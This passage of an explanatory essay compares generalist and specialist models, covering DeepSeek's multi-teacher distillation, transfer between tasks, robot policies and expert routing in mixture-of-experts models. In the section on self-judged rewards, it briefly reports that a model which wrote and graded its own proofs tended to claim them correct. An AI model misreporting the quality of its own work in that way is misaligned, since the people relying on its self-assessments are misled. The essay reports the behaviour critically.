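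The weights differ too, even within mathematics. V4 has three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them with different length penalties and limits. The highest level has a smaller length penalty and a higher limit than the middle one. On Apex, a mathematics test, the larger V4 model scored 38.3% at the highest level and 27.4% at the middle one. The highest level also adds an instruction to be thorough, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

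When no simple check exists, the V4 model judges its own attempts against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek considers the resulting scores highly robust, but its earlier work on proofs gives reason for caution. A model that wrote and graded a proof in one go tended to claim the proof was correct.

### Merging the specialists

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described using it to transfer reasoning skills from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series to a general-purpose model. For V3.2, the specialist models generated the student's training data. DeepSeek found that the student was only marginally worse than the specialists, and that the final reinforcement learning stage effectively closed the gap.

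V4's student instead writes its own answers, and training compares its probabilities for each next token with those of the teachers:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i).$$

Here $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is teacher $i$, $w_i$ is that teacher's weight, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ again measures how far apart two distributions are. DeepSeek typically weights each teacher by its importance.

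The formula has the same problem as the lamp example if it uses every teacher on every prompt. If one teacher gives "leave it on" a probability of 0.99, another gives it 0.01, and their weights are equal, the student's loss is lowest at 0.5, which matches neither teacher. DeepSeek avoids this by having the student learn from the teacher relevant to the task, such as the mathematics teacher for mathematical reasoning.

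The last stage therefore has a single objective, to match the relevant teacher, which could be called general-purpose. This objective relies on teachers that learned what a good proof or a good program is from their own rewards, so distillation passes on the results of separate rewards without removing the need for them. DeepSeek's reports show that a general-purpose model can depend on many separate rewards, though they do not establish how other companies train their models.

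### Positive and negative transfer

Besides negative transfer, where training on one task harms another, there is *positive transfer*, where it helps. The transfer from task B to task A is

$$T = \text{score on A after training on A and B} - \text{score on A after training on A alone}.$$

A fair comparison has to specify the training budget. If training on B replaces some of the training on A, the model may score lower on A only because it had less training on A.

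Suppose a robot should hold a wine glass with a force of 2 newtons and a pan with 6, and its loss on each is the square of its error. If it cannot tell which object it is holding, it minimizes the total loss by using 4 newtons for both, which is wrong by 2 each time. If it can tell, it can learn to use 2 and 6, and the plain sum of the two losses falls to zero. Summing the losses causes no harm when the network has the information and capacity to treat the tasks differently. When it doesn't, combining the losses in a more elaborate way can lead to a different compromise, but no single force suits both objects.

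*DeepSeek-V3.2* reported that a single stage of mixed reinforcement learning balanced the domains well and avoided *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning a new task erases an old one. Six months later, *DeepSeek-V4* reported that mixed reinforcement learning often makes performance worse, and that DeepSeek had replaced it with distillation. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same model, so it is unclear how much mixed reinforcement learning hurts performance.

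*Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) compares general and specialist models more directly. The researchers trained one navigation policy to work with many arrangements of cameras, and used the same method to train specialists with one fixed arrangement each. The general policy's success rate was 2% lower, a small loss for a policy that works on a family of robots. In simulation, it also performed about as well as a leading design made for single-camera quadrotors. But every policy had the same task, so the experiment measures the loss from covering different sensors, not different aims. Negative transfer can be much larger when a model cannot tell its situations apart, as happened with the zero-shot models trained across several grid worlds.

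There is also evidence of positive transfer between robot tasks. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a general robot policy that sometimes succeeded and let it practise many tasks. They then tested it on tasks it had not practised, comparing three ways of learning from the shared experience:

- The first method trained the policy to imitate its own successful attempts.
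- The second left the policy unchanged and trained a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. At each decision, the policy proposed several actions and the robot took the one the critic rated highest.
- The third method also trained a critic, then changed the policy so that it produced actions the critic rated highly.

As the number of practice tasks grew, both methods with a critic prevented forgetting and improved performance on new tasks. Imitating successes helped much less, possibly because it discarded failures, which the critic also learned from. The third method did best. The variety of tasks also mattered, and practice worked best when the tasks required different strategies.

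These results show that separate tasks can help each other in one network, whereas the finite-energy argument assumes that each task benefits only from the energy directed at it. They do not show that the tasks can share a reward that stays the same for every task. The reward in Korniak and colleagues' setup takes the task as an input, and Korniak and colleagues say that improvement on arbitrary, unrelated tasks is unrealistic.

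### Generalists and specialists in mathematics

DeepSeek also released V3.2-Speciale, which had the same starting point as V3.2 but trained only on reasoning data, with a smaller length penalty and the proof rewards from *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It scored higher on all four of these mathematics tests, but it also wrote more:

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 tokens | 96.0%, 23,000 tokens |
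| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, 19,000 tokens | 99.2%, 27,000 tokens |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2%, 18,000 tokens | 94.4%, 25,000 tokens |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3%, 27,000 tokens | 84.5%, 45,000 tokens |

These gaps come from a difference between rewards, and they would exist even if learning other tasks, such as writing letters, did no harm to V3.2's mathematics. Speciale used between 39% and 67% more tokens, and DeepSeek says V3.2 scored lower because of its stricter length limit. The company wanted a cheaper and faster model for general release, so it penalized length more heavily.

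A newer general-purpose model can outscore an older specialist. V4 later scored 89.8% on IMOAnswerBench, above Speciale, while also handling writing, search and programming. But V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with Speciale's 671 billion, so the result does not show that generality helped.

V4 also did well at formal proofs in Lean. With a limited number of attempts and simple tools, it outperformed Seed Prover, an earlier theorem-proving system. With far more computation, it scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam competition, beating Aristotle, another theorem-proving system, and matching the best known result. Here the model first wrote solutions in prose and filtered them by checking its own work, and an agent then used the remaining solutions to write the Lean proofs. So the general model relied on a procedure designed for theorem proving, and one of its teachers was a mathematics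 specialist.

### Generalists and specialists in robotics

The most direct robotic comparison is in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a single model with about five billion parameters against the specialists from Physical Intelligence's earlier work, $\pi^*_{0.6}$. Without further training for any particular task, $\pi_{0.7}$ was competitive with the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it completed more successful attempts per hour on varied laundry and on boxes. It also closely matched specialists trained by imitation on other tasks, such as peeling vegetables and making a peanut butter sandwich.

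The model has one training objective, which is to predict the actions in recordings from the camera images and a prompt. It receives no reward for coffee or laundry. But separate rewards still shaped its training data, because the recordings include attempts that the $\pi^*_{0.6}$ specialists made during their own reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues describe this as a kind of distillation, in which the generalist can acquire abilities that the specialists learned by reward.

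People also scored the quality of recorded attempts from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and the model received these labels along with the length of each attempt. When the researchers run the model, they ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of recorded attempts matched. Someone still has to specify the designer's preference between speed and quality, but now in the prompt instead of the reward.

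Removing the labels made the model worse on all the $\pi^*_{0.6}$ tasks, and so did removing every recording of a model acting on its own. Successes per hour fell the most. Those recordings included ordinary evaluation runs as well as the specialists' attempts, so the second test does not isolate the specialists' contribution.

The generalist also did things for which it had no specialist to copy. For example, it folded a T-shirt with a larger, heavier pair of arms that had never folded laundry in training, and did as well as expert human operators did on their first tries with those arms. This is strong evidence that training on one robot body can improve performance on another.

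Specialist models can still be useful when a good generalist exists. *FIERCE* (2026) argues that the reason to train one is now to balance performance against computation, not that small models are inherently more capable. It uses a generalist's recorded attempts to begin training a smaller specialist, which then improves through practice and runs without the generalist. A household robot with a small battery might need such a model even if a larger one could do the same job.

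### How far the experts specialise

Goldfeder and colleagues can reply to all these successes with their prediction that a generalist will match a specialist only if it specialises internally. They point to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which many layers contain a set of small subnetworks called experts, and a *router* chooses a few of them to process each token. In most layers of the larger V4 model, the router chooses six of 384 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. Only about 3% of the model's parameters are active at a time.

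Nothing in the design guarantees that each "expert" subnetwork specialises in a subject such as algebra or law, despite the name. V4's term against overusing parts of the network even discourages such specialisation, because it penalises sending nearly all of a text's tokens to the same few experts.

*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how routing differed between subjects in five models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and GLM families. Its *domain isolation* score is 1 minus the average similarity between one subject's use of the experts and that of the other subjects. The score is 0 if every subject uses the experts in the same proportions, and 1 if no two subjects share an expert. For example, if 80% of mathematics tokens go to one expert and 20% to another, and the proportions are reversed for law, the score is 0.53.

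| Model | Isolation of mathematics | Range over all test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.51 | 0.37–0.58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.42 | 0.26–0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 0.22–0.40 |

These models specialise partly, and some do so more than others. Different subjects share many of the same experts. Across all five models, an expert remained active for ten tokens in a row in less than 1% of cases, which is still more often than chance would produce. None of the models comes close to having a separate set of experts for a subject such as mathematics.

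Wang and colleagues call specialisation necessary but not sufficient for good performance, but their evidence that it is necessary is weak. Specialisation was associated with better results in mathematics and programming, but the association was absent or negative in some other subjects. They also compared only three models, which differ in many other ways.

They also trained a Qwen3 model on medical and legal text while steering it towards experts that had already specialised in those subjects. Accuracy rose from 66% to 94.48%, a gain of 28.5 percentage points (the paper calls it a 42.8% absolute gain, but that is the relative increase). The extra medical and legal text alone could account for much of this. To measure the effect of the steering, the researchers would need to compare the result with the same training without it.

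### How to test the prediction

The prediction of internal specialisation is hard to test until somebody defines the term. If a network writes proofs for one prompt and moves a robot arm for another, its internal activity must differ between the two. If any such difference counts as specialisation, no result could refute the prediction. Goldfeder and colleagues mention routing, modules and dedicated submodels, which suggests they mean something stricter, that some parts of the network serve mainly one task.

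A fair test would train one network on two tasks and compare it with two specialists of the same design, each given as much training on its task as the generalist had on that task. If the generalist matched both specialists, the researchers would check whether some of its parts mainly served one task. If the network routes inputs to different experts, they could check whether its routing differs more between the two tasks than between two batches of the same task. Routing records would not be enough, because a network can also divide its work within an expert, and some networks have no experts. So the researchers would switch off the parts most active on the first task and measure how much performance fell on each task.

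If switching off those parts lowered the score on proofs by 30 points and the score on laundry by 2, that would support the prediction. If it lowered both by about 30, and switching off the parts most active on laundry did the same, the generalist would have matched the specialists without dedicated parts, and the prediction would be false for that pair of tasks.

The published results do not include this test. DeepSeek's models match or beat specialists in mathematics, but the routing measurements come from older models and did not involve switching parts off. $\pi_{0.7}$ has no separate module for each task, and the same 860-million-parameter component produces the movements for both coffee and laundry. This is evidence against the idea that a generalist needs visibly separate submodels, though different parts of the component could still have specialized in different tasks during training.
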